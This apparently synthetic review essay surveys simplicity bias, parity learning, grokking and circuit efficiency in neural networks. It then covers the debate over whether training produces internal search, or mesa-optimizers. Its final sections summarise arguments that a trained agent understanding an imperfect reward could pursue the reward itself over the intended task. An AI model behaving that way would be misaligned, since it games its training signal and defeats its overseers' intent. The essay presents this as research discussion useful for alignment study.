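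Changing the training objective gave a more informative result. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with one on large outputs, which stops a strong feature from dominating so completely. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The new network still used colour, and like the ordinary one it scored 9.4% on blank images that had only the misleading colour. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape, which had been available to learn all along, could outweigh them. The researchers tuned all the methods using the test images, so the scores are optimistic.

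They also trained a larger network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. With ordinary training, the network was 94.6% accurate overall but only 40.4% accurate on blond men, its worst group. A version of the output penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. This version had four settings to tune, so the gain may be harder to obtain when nobody knows which group the network is likely to classify poorly.

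### Networks that ignore a complex feature

To test for a preference between rules, researchers need features that are equally reliable but differ in complexity. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such datasets in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In one, each example had 50 coordinates, any one of which determined the class. A rule using the first coordinate needed only a single threshold to separate the classes. A rule using any of the other 49 needed four, because the classes alternated in five bands along each of them.

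After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of chosen coordinates between examples, so those coordinates no longer carried information about the class. Shuffling the simple coordinate lowered the network's score for separating the classes to 0.5, which is chance, while shuffling the complex ones left it at a perfect 1.0. The network had ignored 49 reliable features, although networks quickly learn such banded features in practice.

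They found the same pattern with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. The networks relied on the digit alone. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the design to ten digits matched with ten classes of photograph, then mismatched them in the test images. The network relied mainly on the digits.

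Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Nobody can list the features of a natural photograph in order of complexity, so it is hard to know how often networks ignore reliable features on real-world data.

Other researchers studied the order of learning on more ordinary data. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that networks begin with an essentially linear classifier and become more complex as training continues. It left open why the linear stage occurs and which measure of complexity rises during training. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti et al., 2022) and *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing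 Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024) described a similar progression, in which networks learn simple statistics of the data, such as averages, before more complicated ones.

### When the parts pay only together

To examine the premise about mechanisms with several parts, we need a task in which no shallow rule helps at all, such as parity. Each input is a string of bits with values 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. No combination of fewer than k of these bits correlates with the label, so a network gains nothing until it combines all k.

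Gradient descent still has a small gradient to follow, because a neuron with small random weights already combines the bits very weakly. For a suitable activation function, its output correlates with the label roughly in proportion to the product of its weights on the relevant bits. The gradient on each of these weights is therefore proportional to the product of the others, which is tiny but nonzero unless one of them is zero.

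In a simplified model, mechanisms with more parts take longer to learn. Suppose a mechanism's influence is the product of several equal parts, each starting at 0.1, and the ideal influence is 1. Gradient descent brings a one-part mechanism to half the ideal influence in 0.6 units of time, a two-part mechanism in 2.3, and a four-part mechanism in about 50.

During the first 43 of those 50 units, the four-part mechanism reduces the loss by only about 1%, but each part grows from 0.1 to 0.27 and the gradient on each part becomes 19 times as large. The loss curve looks flat and then drops suddenly, even though the weights progress steadily throughout. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped learning or is searching at random.

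In real training, random variation in the examples can also hide a small gradient. At the start, the gradient on each part of the four-part mechanism is about 0.001, and it takes roughly a million examples to distinguish a correlation that small from noise. Irrelevant bits make this harder because the network has to find the right combination among many.

A task is much easier to learn if partial solutions already reduce the loss. The 2023 paper *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* measures this difficulty by the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must combine at once to make further progress. The product of four bits has a leap of 4. If the target is instead x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the leap is 1, because the network can learn the first term and then add one bit at a time.

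The paper conjectures that, up to logarithmic factors, training time grows as the number of inputs raised to the power of the leap or 2, whichever is larger. With 100 inputs, that factor is 100 million for the product alone and 10,000 for the sum. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks under further assumptions. A mechanism with many parts is therefore slow to learn if only the complete mechanism reduces the loss, and much faster to learn if each stage does.

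Even a network that solves parity may use a shallow mechanism. In the two-bit case, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen found that the hidden neurons of a standard network divided into four types, one for each possible input. A network with four hand-specified pathways, each active on a single input, closely reproduced the standard network's learning curve. The solution was a table of cases, which would need 16 entries for four bits and over a million for twenty.

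### Starting weights and architecture

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a more precise account of why learning proceeds in stages. The account relies on saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions, like a mountain pass. The paper proves that wherever the gradient is zero in a narrow network, a wider network of the same type has points where it computes the same function and the gradient is also zero. These points are usually saddles in the wider network, so training can approach one, slow down, and then leave by bringing another unit into use.

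In this theory, a solution is simple if it needs few units, which may be neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads. A simple solution can still be a general mechanism. For example, the circuit that completes repeated sequences needs only two attention heads in its basic form, yet it works for tokens it has never encountered. So evidence that networks add units one by one does not show that they learn heuristics before general mechanisms.

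The factor that determines which unit is learned next depends on the architecture. In linear networks, it is the strength of the signals in the data. In a simplified form of attention, Zhang and colleagues found that differences in the starting weights determine the order in which heads are learned, through growth similar to dv/dt = v². Under this equation, if one unit starts at 0.001 and an equally useful one at 0.0009, the second is still at 0.009 when the first reaches 1, so an initial difference of about 10% has grown to more than a hundredfold.

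Their simulations supported this distinction. Making all the signals equally strong removed every plateau after the first in linear networks but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Adding attention heads also shortened its plateaus, because the best starting values were then closer together, whereas widening a linear network had little effect. Larger random starting weights made the stages less pronounced in both kinds of model.

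These analyses cover two-layer networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes extending them to the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) have since analysed the first stage in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. When a deep network with small starting weights leaves the saddle at zero along the best direction, one component dominates the weights of its deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, that component is at least twice as strong as any other.

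*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that small starting weights, greater depth, noisier gradients and penalties on large weights strengthen the tendency to learn some parts of a task before others. In lazy training, the opposite extreme, a network's output changes a great deal while its weights hardly move, so the matrix K in the formula for mechanism strengths stays constant. Two-layer pathways with signal strengths of 1 and 0.5 would then divide the output about 80 to 20, as single-weight pathways do.

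Lazy training does not prevent shallow learning, however. In the experiments with input and output routes, networks with large starting weights solved the trained routes but failed on new ones because they never formed the shared representation. Simon and colleagues also report that lazy networks tend to learn simple functions because of the architecture and the data. They cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to lazy training, so it may not have the winner-take-all character of the two-pathway example.

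A rival to the slope-based explanation of simplicity bias is that gradient descent may often find simple functions partly because more parameter settings produce them. Valle-Perez and colleagues (2018), as described by Belrose and colleagues, estimated how likely randomly drawn parameters that fit the training data perfectly were to produce each function. These probabilities correlated well with how often gradient descent found the same functions. This could explain which solution training reaches, but it would not by itself explain the order in which a network learns.

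### When the shallow rule leaves errors

Rivals run out of gradient only if the shallow rule removes the error. Suppose the corner feature now points the wrong way in 10% of training cases, while the exit feature is always reliable. With two weights in each pathway and starting strengths of 0.001, the corner pathway still grows first and reaches half its peak strength after about 4 units of time. But its mistakes leave an error that only the exit pathway can remove. The exit pathway overtakes it at about 14 units and eventually supplies the whole output, while the corner pathway's share falls to zero, compared with 98% when the corner feature was also reliable.

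Real networks do not always make this correction. Shah and colleagues built a version of their dataset in which the simple coordinate could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex coordinates could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate and generalised worse as a result. Starvation alone cannot explain this, because the simple rule left errors that the complex features could have removed. One likely reason for the difference is that the exit pathway needs only two weights to grow, whereas a network has to coordinate several neurons to use a coordinate with five bands.

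## When a general mechanism replaces shallow ones

In the last example, the exit pathway overtook the corner pathway because the corner rule kept making mistakes. A general mechanism can also replace an earlier one that makes no mistakes in training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small synthetic datasets and tested them on held-out examples. Some networks fitted the training examples perfectly but scored no better than chance on the held-out ones, then reached perfect test accuracy after much more training. The researchers called this "grokking". Networks with smaller training sets needed more training to reach that accuracy.

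Grokking is a problem for the premise that competing mechanisms stop receiving gradient once a shallow rule has removed the training error. These networks had almost no training error left, yet something caused the general mechanism to keep developing.

### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 exceeds 113 by 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy came close to 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

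Nanda and colleagues then worked out the finished network's algorithm from its weights. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency. It uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y to compute the sine and cosine of the two inputs' summed angle. A full turn leads back to the start, so the wrap-around at 113 needs no separate rule. The network scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.

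A single circle separates the candidates poorly. For the sum 100 + 20, with k = 14, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 7. The network therefore used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the wrong answer 15 would score only 1.4.

Interventions support this description. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The hidden neurons affect the output almost entirely through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

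Once they knew the final algorithm, they used two measures to track how much of it was present earlier in training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the general circuit grows. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the answers come to depend on the general circuit.

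During the first 1,400 epochs, the training loss and the excluded loss fell together, as one would expect if the network was memorising. From epoch 1,400 to about 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The general circuit had therefore been forming for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. The test loss then fell over the next few thousand epochs, as the network lost its memorised answers.

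These measures work only in hindsight, because researchers must understand the finished circuit before they can look for it in earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when test accuracy would jump.

### Why the memorising circuit loses

Weight decay provided the missing push. This common addition to the loss penalises the sum of the squared weights (the square root of that sum is called the parameter norm), so each update shrinks every weight slightly unless the gradient from the data offsets the shrinkage. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, a general name for measures that discourage overfitting.

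Varma, Shah and colleagues built a theory on this observation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They consider a network with a memorising circuit and a general circuit, both of which give the right answer to every training example. Training can still reduce the cross-entropy loss by making the right answers more confident, which normally takes larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights back down. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same confidence with a smaller weight norm. When the general circuit is more efficient, strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit lowers the total loss.

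Training can favour the general circuit without foresight because weight decay is part of the score that training improves. At each step, weight decay gives the circuit an immediate advantage that the error alone would not.

A delay before generalisation also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues tested this with a simulation of two ready-made circuits whose strengths could change. When both could grow equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss, so no grokking occurred. When the general circuit was both slower and less efficient, test loss never fell.

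In their model, a circuit with output strength w needs a norm of P·w^(1/κ), where P is the norm it needs at strength 1 and κ measures how steeply output rises as the weights grow. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ. Their simulation used P = 1 for the general circuit, P = 2 for the memorising circuit and κ = 1.2. If the network needs a total strength of 9 and the penalty is the sum of the squared norms, the penalty is 156 for the memorising circuit alone and 39 for the general circuit alone. The penalty is lowest, at 36, when the general circuit has a strength of 8 and the memorising circuit has a strength of 1.

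With κ = 2, the same three arrangements have penalties of 36, 9 and 12, so the general circuit alone has the lowest penalty. In this model, the less efficient circuit keeps some strength when κ is below 2 and loses all of it when κ is 2 or more.

The remaining question is why a general circuit should be more efficient. A memorising circuit has to change for nearly every example added to the training set, while the general circuit already gives the right answer. To put numbers on this, suppose the general circuit's squared norm at strength 1 is always 1, while the memorising circuit's is proportional to the number of examples and equals 1 at 1,000 examples. With κ = 1.2, the balance shifts as follows:

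| Training examples | Norm of memorising circuit at strength 1 | General strength : memorising strength |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.5 | 1 : 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 : 1 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 8 : 1 |

Here the critical dataset size, at which the two circuits are equally efficient, is 1,000. Multiplying the weight-decay penalty by ten would leave these ratios unchanged, since the penalty would grow by the same factor for both circuits.

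### Testing the account in both directions

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers doing addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no pattern to find. As the training set grew, these networks needed a larger norm to reach the same confidence. Networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm needed about the same norm at every dataset size.

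They also predicted that grokking could run backwards. They took networks that had generalised perfectly after training on all the pairs, then continued training on a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. When they repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, accuracy often fell to nearly zero there too.

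This reversal, called ungrokking, shows that a network can lose a general mechanism it has acquired. The subset contained no new examples and no changed answers, so the general algorithm remained correct throughout. Training removed it anyway, because memorising the smaller set required a smaller weight norm. Weight decay therefore does not favour general mechanisms as such.

Near the critical size, neither circuit should have much of an advantage. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%. The theory allowed for this result but did not strictly require it.

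The threshold is less definite than the worked example suggests. Efficiency varied widely with the random starting weights, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than some general ones. One network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 training pairs. Networks that had already generalised fell to that level only when Varma and colleagues cut the training data to between 800 and 1,000 pairs. The researchers therefore call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept.

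A more serious gap is that other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, although it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency that acts in the same direction as weight decay. They also leave open why the general circuit develops more slowly. A plausible reason is that its parts reduce the loss only when combined, as with parity.

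The length of the delay before generalisation depends partly on the network's initial parameters. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic datasets. Barez and colleagues report that controlling the initial parameter norm is enough to produce or eliminate grokking. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no circuits in the sense used here. A sudden late rise in test accuracy is therefore weak evidence by itself that one circuit has replaced another. In modular addition, the evidence for replacement comes from measuring the circuits.

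### Competition among general circuits

The trigonometric algorithm can use many frequencies, which compete with one another and with memorisation. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied addition modulo 59, where 29 frequencies are possible. The random starting weights contained a faint trace of every frequency, but typically only three to five remained by the end of training.

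Circles with stronger traces at the start were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate across many runs. Ding and colleagues then changed the strength of single circles before training. A circle made much stronger than the rest survived close to 100% of the time, while one made much weaker rarely survived. Because 59 is prime, the circles are individually mathematically equivalent, so the "fittest" circles in the title were mostly those with a head start, as with the attention heads in the last section.

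Weight decay drove this competition too. Without it, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise. More circles survived when the network had more dimensions to represent each number.

The surviving circles also depended on one another. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one from a trained network, it could no longer do the task. With two circles left, its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. Linear equations in which each circle's growth depends on the current strength of the others fitted early training well. Some pairs of circles promoted each other's growth and other pairs hindered it, much as the shared terms in the formula for mechanism strengths allow.

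### When the general strategy fades

In some networks the more general mechanism comes first and then disappears. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image for the network to label. The third image always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept its label throughout training.

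The network could solve this in two ways. It could find the matching image and copy its label, a form of in-context learning that still works if the labels change. Or it could memorise the labels of all 12,800 classes and choose whichever of the two labels in the sequence belonged to the third image. To find out which strategy dominated, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in test sequences, so copying and memory gave opposite answers.

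Copying dominated at first. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, but the balance shifted towards memory until copying faded away. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying was disadvantaged because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, while the memorised strategy matched a drawing to a fixed label. When they made the two drawings identical, copying persisted.

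Both strategies also used attention heads in the second layer to carry a label from the sequence to the output, and the network switched between them mainly by changing its first layer. When Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data that only copying could solve, it made little progress for a long time. When they started it with the second-layer weights from a network that had ended up with the memorised strategy, it quickly learned to copy. In the original run, copying had apparently formed early because the slower development of the memorised strategy helped form second-layer weights that both needed.

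Regularisation may also affect whether the general strategy lasts. Varma and colleagues mention other work by Singh's group in which in-context learning faded without weight decay and remained strong with it. They propose that circuit efficiency explains this, but did not test the explanation on that task.

### Four costs behind the word "simple"

If we describe grokking as a simple solution replacing a complicated one, "simple" may refer to at least four different measures of complexity, and a mechanism that is simple by one can be complicated by another.

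Weight norm has the best evidence. Weight decay penalises it directly, and Varma and colleagues measured how the norm changed with dataset size. However, a network with a low norm can still have many parts, because weight decay can favour redundant copies. If a network needs an output of 1 and adds up its weights to get it, a single weight of 1 has a squared norm of 1, while a hundred weights of 0.01 have a squared norm of 0.01. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, networks with embeddings of ordinary size almost always kept three or more circles, although a network that started with only the two strongest circles reached a loss of about one ten-millionth.

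Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a mechanism. A table of the answers to Nanda and colleagues' roughly 3,800 training pairs would take about 26,000 bits and grow with every added pair, while the trigonometric rule would stay the same length. A preference for shorter descriptions would therefore also produce a critical dataset size, so finding one does not show whether norm or description length is responsible. The dependence on weight decay points to norm, but the loss had no explicit penalty on description length, and these experiments did not vary the two separately.

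Parameter volume is the share of all parameter settings that produce a given function. The work by Valle-Perez and colleagues described in the last section suggests that this volume influences which functions training finds. The researcher Beren Millidge has proposed that it could explain grokking if a network drifts at random among solutions that fit the training data perfectly until it reaches the larger region where the general ones lie. Nanda and colleagues' results are evidence against this explanation for modular addition. The general circuit in their network grew steadily, and they used the whole training set for every update, so no sampling noise could drive a random walk.

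Running time is the number of steps a mechanism takes. An ordinary transformer passes every input through the same layers, whether they implement a lookup table or an algorithm, so standard training does not penalise extra steps that fit within those layers. A mechanism that needs more successive steps than the layers allow cannot run in one pass, however short its description. The modular-addition experiments provide no evidence that training selects for speed. Anyone arguing that training favours compact programs therefore needs to specify which kind of compactness they mean and explain why it would lower the loss.

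### Models that see most text once

Grokking experiments repeat a few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas language models usually see most of their pretraining text about once. Memorising a sentence does little to reduce the loss on the next, different sentence, so a circuit that stores individual examples helps much less at first than it does in modular addition. Heuristics that work on a lot of new text are more likely to take its place. The norm of such a heuristic need not grow with every added example, so the efficiency argument does not guarantee that more data will eventually remove it.

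Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic networks, but they do not expect the same sharp transition. Their explanation relies on a gap between one family of fast, inefficient circuits and one family of slow, efficient ones. Language modelling uses many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and these vary widely in speed and efficiency. If their account carries over, general mechanisms should form mainly for patterns with many varied examples. If a pattern covers only a handful of cases, memorising them could remain more efficient however large the corpus is.

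Direct evidence is scarce. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, from a pretraining run that went through the data about once. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low, and measured generalisation by accuracy on benchmark questions after lightly fine-tuning the model to follow instructions. Performance began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a large number of passages, and mathematics and coding needed many more than common-sense questions did. The delay between memorisation and generalisation varied across groups of passages and questions, so there was no single transition for all the data.

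These delays are hard to compare with grokking in modular addition. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the loss on a passage can settle before the model has trained on it, and earlier studies might have counted this as generalisation. They also grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, so the jump in accuracy within each group is partly a result of the grouping.

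Their measurements inside the model avoid the second problem. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many subnetworks. After the loss on a set of passages levelled off, the routes that different passages took through the model kept becoming more alike. This suggests that a large model's computation can keep reorganising, with different inputs sharing more of it, while the training loss hardly changes. But Li and colleagues did not isolate a memorising circuit and a general one, so they could not show that one replaced the other.

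Pretraining may come to resemble the small experiments. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking is becoming relevant because developers are running out of new high-quality text and may train for longer on the text they have. It raises this as a possibility and does not test it. Repeating the text would give a general mechanism more time to form, but it would also increase how much memorising individual passages lowers the training loss.

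## Does training favour internal search?

In the grokking experiments, a general mechanism displaced a memorising one when it could produce the same answers with smaller weights. Internal search is also general, since one routine can solve problems that never occurred in training. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether training tends to produce it, partly because they mean different things by "search".

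### What counts as search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm; the person who designed it did the searching. The paper calls a trained network that is itself an optimizer a "mesa-optimizer".

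In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Ivan Vendrov defines "search" as any process that evaluates several candidates before returning the best one. In the comments, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth defended a broader definition, in which a search process takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, by whatever method.

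In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) divides optimisation differently. A selection process can try any option and get feedback on it, and only its final output matters. A control process acts in the world and takes a single path, so each action affects what it can do next. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by its sensors and flies only once.

Four simple systems show how far these definitions differ. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off. A lookup table stores an answer for every input. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, keeps a list of partial routes and repeatedly extends the one whose distance so far plus estimated distance remaining is lowest. Gaussian elimination solves a set of linear equations by subtracting multiples of one equation from another until the answer can be read off.

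| System | Evaluates several candidates? | Solves a broad class of problems? | Selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Control |
| Lookup table | No | Only if it is enormous | Neither by itself |
| A* | Yes | Yes | Selection |
| Gaussian elimination | No | Yes, if linear equations are a broad enough class | Neither |

Another participant objected that Wentworth's definition seemed to include lookup tables, and Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. There are usually too many possible problems for a network to rely on a lookup table. For example, a 10-by-10 grid where each cell is either open or a wall has about 10³⁰ possible layouts, so no network could store a route for each.

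Real systems can combine these categories. A chess program is a controller, because every move counts, but it chooses its moves by selecting among simulated continuations. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target and then calculate its course from a formula. Such a missile would plan without searching, because it represents what will happen but never compares alternatives.

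Part of the dispute is therefore about what "search" means. Vendrov estimates that people solving a hard problem evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. He calls this "not very search-like", while Wentworth counts it as an advanced form of search. Below, "search" has the narrower meaning of working out the consequences of several alternatives before producing an output. Whether a network does this is an empirical question.

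### The argument from compression

Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known case for expecting search. One can set it out in four premises:

1. On a varied enough task, good performance requires different behaviour in almost every instance.
2. A network can't store a separate answer for every instance, and training favours compact solutions.
3. A short search program can replace the stored answers by working out each one when it is needed.
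4. Gradient descent can reach such a program through small changes that improve the score.

They illustrate the effect of variety with a simple model. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits in total and the environment has N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. If training tunes the responses directly, each instance gets P/N bits. If training instead spends f(x) bits on a search routine that supplies x bits in whatever instance the network faces, each instance gets

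(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, let P be 1,000 and suppose each bit of search takes 50 bits of training. Using all the training for search gives each instance 20 bits, however many instances there are. Direct tuning gives each instance 100 bits if there are 10 instances, but only 1 bit if there are 1,000. Search therefore gives more bits per instance when there are more than 50 instances.

This result depends on the instances having nothing in common. If one heuristic works for 25 instances, then 1,000 instances need only 40 policies. Direct tuning then gives each policy 25 bits and beats search again. If the exit is always in the top right corner, "go up and to the right" works in many mazes, so the number of different mazes is a poor measure of variety. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifying assumptions.

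A network that relied on pure memorisation could store only a limited number of routes. A route of 50 moves, each in one of four directions, takes 100 bits to store. The cheese-maze network's 3.5 million parameters, at 32 bits each, could hold at most about 1.1 million such routes, even with no space set aside for recognising which maze is which. A maze generator can easily produce more mazes than that.

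A search program also saves space on a single long problem. A route with 5,000 left-or-right turns takes 5,000 bits to record, while a program that finds a path through any maze might take 300 bytes, or 2,400 bits. Hubinger and colleagues infer that training on one maze could produce a general maze-solver if the preference for short descriptions is strong enough.

These calculations show that search is more compact than memorisation, but a patchwork of heuristics is a more serious alternative. It might take more space than a search program and far less than a lookup table, and it needs little compute to run. The argument for internal search needs a reason why training would compress the policy all the way to search instead of stopping at a patchwork.

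Gradient descent must also be able to reach the search program. Hubinger and colleagues warn that much of an optimisation algorithm may need to be in place before it improves performance. In that case, learning it would be slow for the same reason as learning parity. But some kinds of search could develop in useful stages. In many games, looking one move ahead already helps, and looking two moves ahead helps more.

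The 2019 paper did not predict that training would always produce internal search. It noted that simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and that developers generally use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours a network of highly tuned heuristics. Its main exceptions to this were games like chess and Go, where programmers had added explicit search because heuristics alone did not perform well enough.

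### Why search has to earn its cost

Vendrov objects that description length ignores running time. Bogosort, a very short sorting program, shuffles a list at random until the items are in order. For a list of ten different items, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers often prefer short programs to save their own time, but this reason doesn't apply to gradient descent.

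A neural network has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each output. Vendrov gives the example of 50 steps in sequence, each with at most 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answer within those limits. Comparing candidate answers leaves less computation for choosing a good one directly.

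Suppose a chess network has this budget of 5 billion operations and needs 1 million to evaluate one position, so it can evaluate 5,000 positions. With 35 legal moves in each position, searching two moves deep, one by each player, requires 1,225 evaluations, and searching three moves deep requires 42,875. The network could search two moves deep, or it could spend the whole budget on recognising patterns in the current position. Training favours whichever gives the lower loss, and the compression argument does not establish which that is.

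Search uses layers that could have done something else. This disadvantage is different from a penalty on running time, since standard training does not penalise a network for using layers it already has, as the last section explained. A larger network could have room for both search and pattern recognition, so Vendrov's argument is weaker wherever extra pattern recognition brings little further improvement.

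Hubinger and colleagues thought that penalties on description length would favour search and penalties on running time would disfavour it. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. The disagreement is therefore about how strongly ordinary training favours short descriptions. The evidence from modular addition suggests that training mainly favours small weights, which do not guarantee a short program.

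Vendrov says his argument does not apply to control, so training could still produce networks that steer towards a goal the way a thermostat does. He also allows that training may favour search in domains with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes. He thinks evolution is a poor guide to neural networks because a genome is much too small to specify every connection in a brain, which pushes evolution towards compact designs, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly.

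### General-purpose heuristics and recursion

Wentworth replied that Vendrov had overestimated how much computation search needs because he pictured it as listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Practical search algorithms use heuristics to avoid most of that work, and some of those heuristics are general. One way to produce them is to relax a problem by ignoring some of its constraints. For example, if one ignores the walls of a maze, the distance to the exit is the number of rows plus the number of columns in between. A* can use this distance to decide which partial route to extend first.

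On an open grid with the exit 20 cells away in the same row, a search that spreads out equally in all directions may examine up to 841 cells, while A* with the distance heuristic needs to examine only the 21 cells on the direct line. Walls reduce this saving, but the same heuristic works for any start and any exit. Wentworth expects many heuristics to depend more on the environment than on the goal, so a network could learn them once and use them for many purposes.

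He also argued that search is recursive. A search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can start with a search for a route to Sacramento, which is a smaller problem of the same kind. A routine that accepts any destination can solve both the whole problem and its parts. This would favour a search process that takes goals as inputs over one with a single goal built in.

Both arguments have limits. A heuristic that helps find winning chess moves may be useless for keeping as many pawns as possible, so learning to serve a new goal can require new heuristics. If a network only ever pursues one goal, training can build that goal into the heuristics from the start. Recursion saves space only if the network can run the same routine repeatedly. In a network that passes each input through its layers once, each repetition needs its own copy of the routine in later layers. Vendrov nevertheless added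 Wentworth's two arguments to the caveats in his post.

### Contextual drives and shard theory

Vendrov's post quotes an earlier claim by Wentworth that compactness probably rules out a policy made up of many computations that each activate in particular situations. Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, predicts roughly such a policy. A shard works like a drive, and consists of computations that similar past rewards strengthened and that become active in similar situations. A mouse with a cheese shard and a corner shard would head for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Mini and colleagues, including Turner, reported this behaviour in the cheese-maze agent.

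Like Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the argument starts from the update rule. When an agent leaves a maze by moving right, training strengthens the computations that produced this move. Across many mazes, it favours computations that choose "right" when the exit is to the right and the way is open. Representing exits and walls helps the network make these choices, but the update creates no comparable pressure to represent the number that the training program records as reward.

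Early in training, these computations are likely to be heuristics. Under shard theory, they can become more sophisticated and use planning, so a drive towards cheese could use a route planner. But several drives would influence the plan, each in its own contexts, whereas Hubinger and colleagues describe one objective that scores every candidate.

Critics of Turner's essay objected that training favours whatever earns more reward. If the reward function is imperfect, they argued, an agent that understands it can earn more by reasoning about the reward than by attempting the intended task, so enough training should strengthen that reasoning. One critic added that Turner's emphasis on local updates also seems to imply that GPT-3, an early large language model, could never progress from associations between words to their meanings.

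Turner replied that the critics' inference does not hold in general. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but people mostly pursue other things, such as food and company. He also pointed out that GPT-3 learned from supervised data, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent tries.

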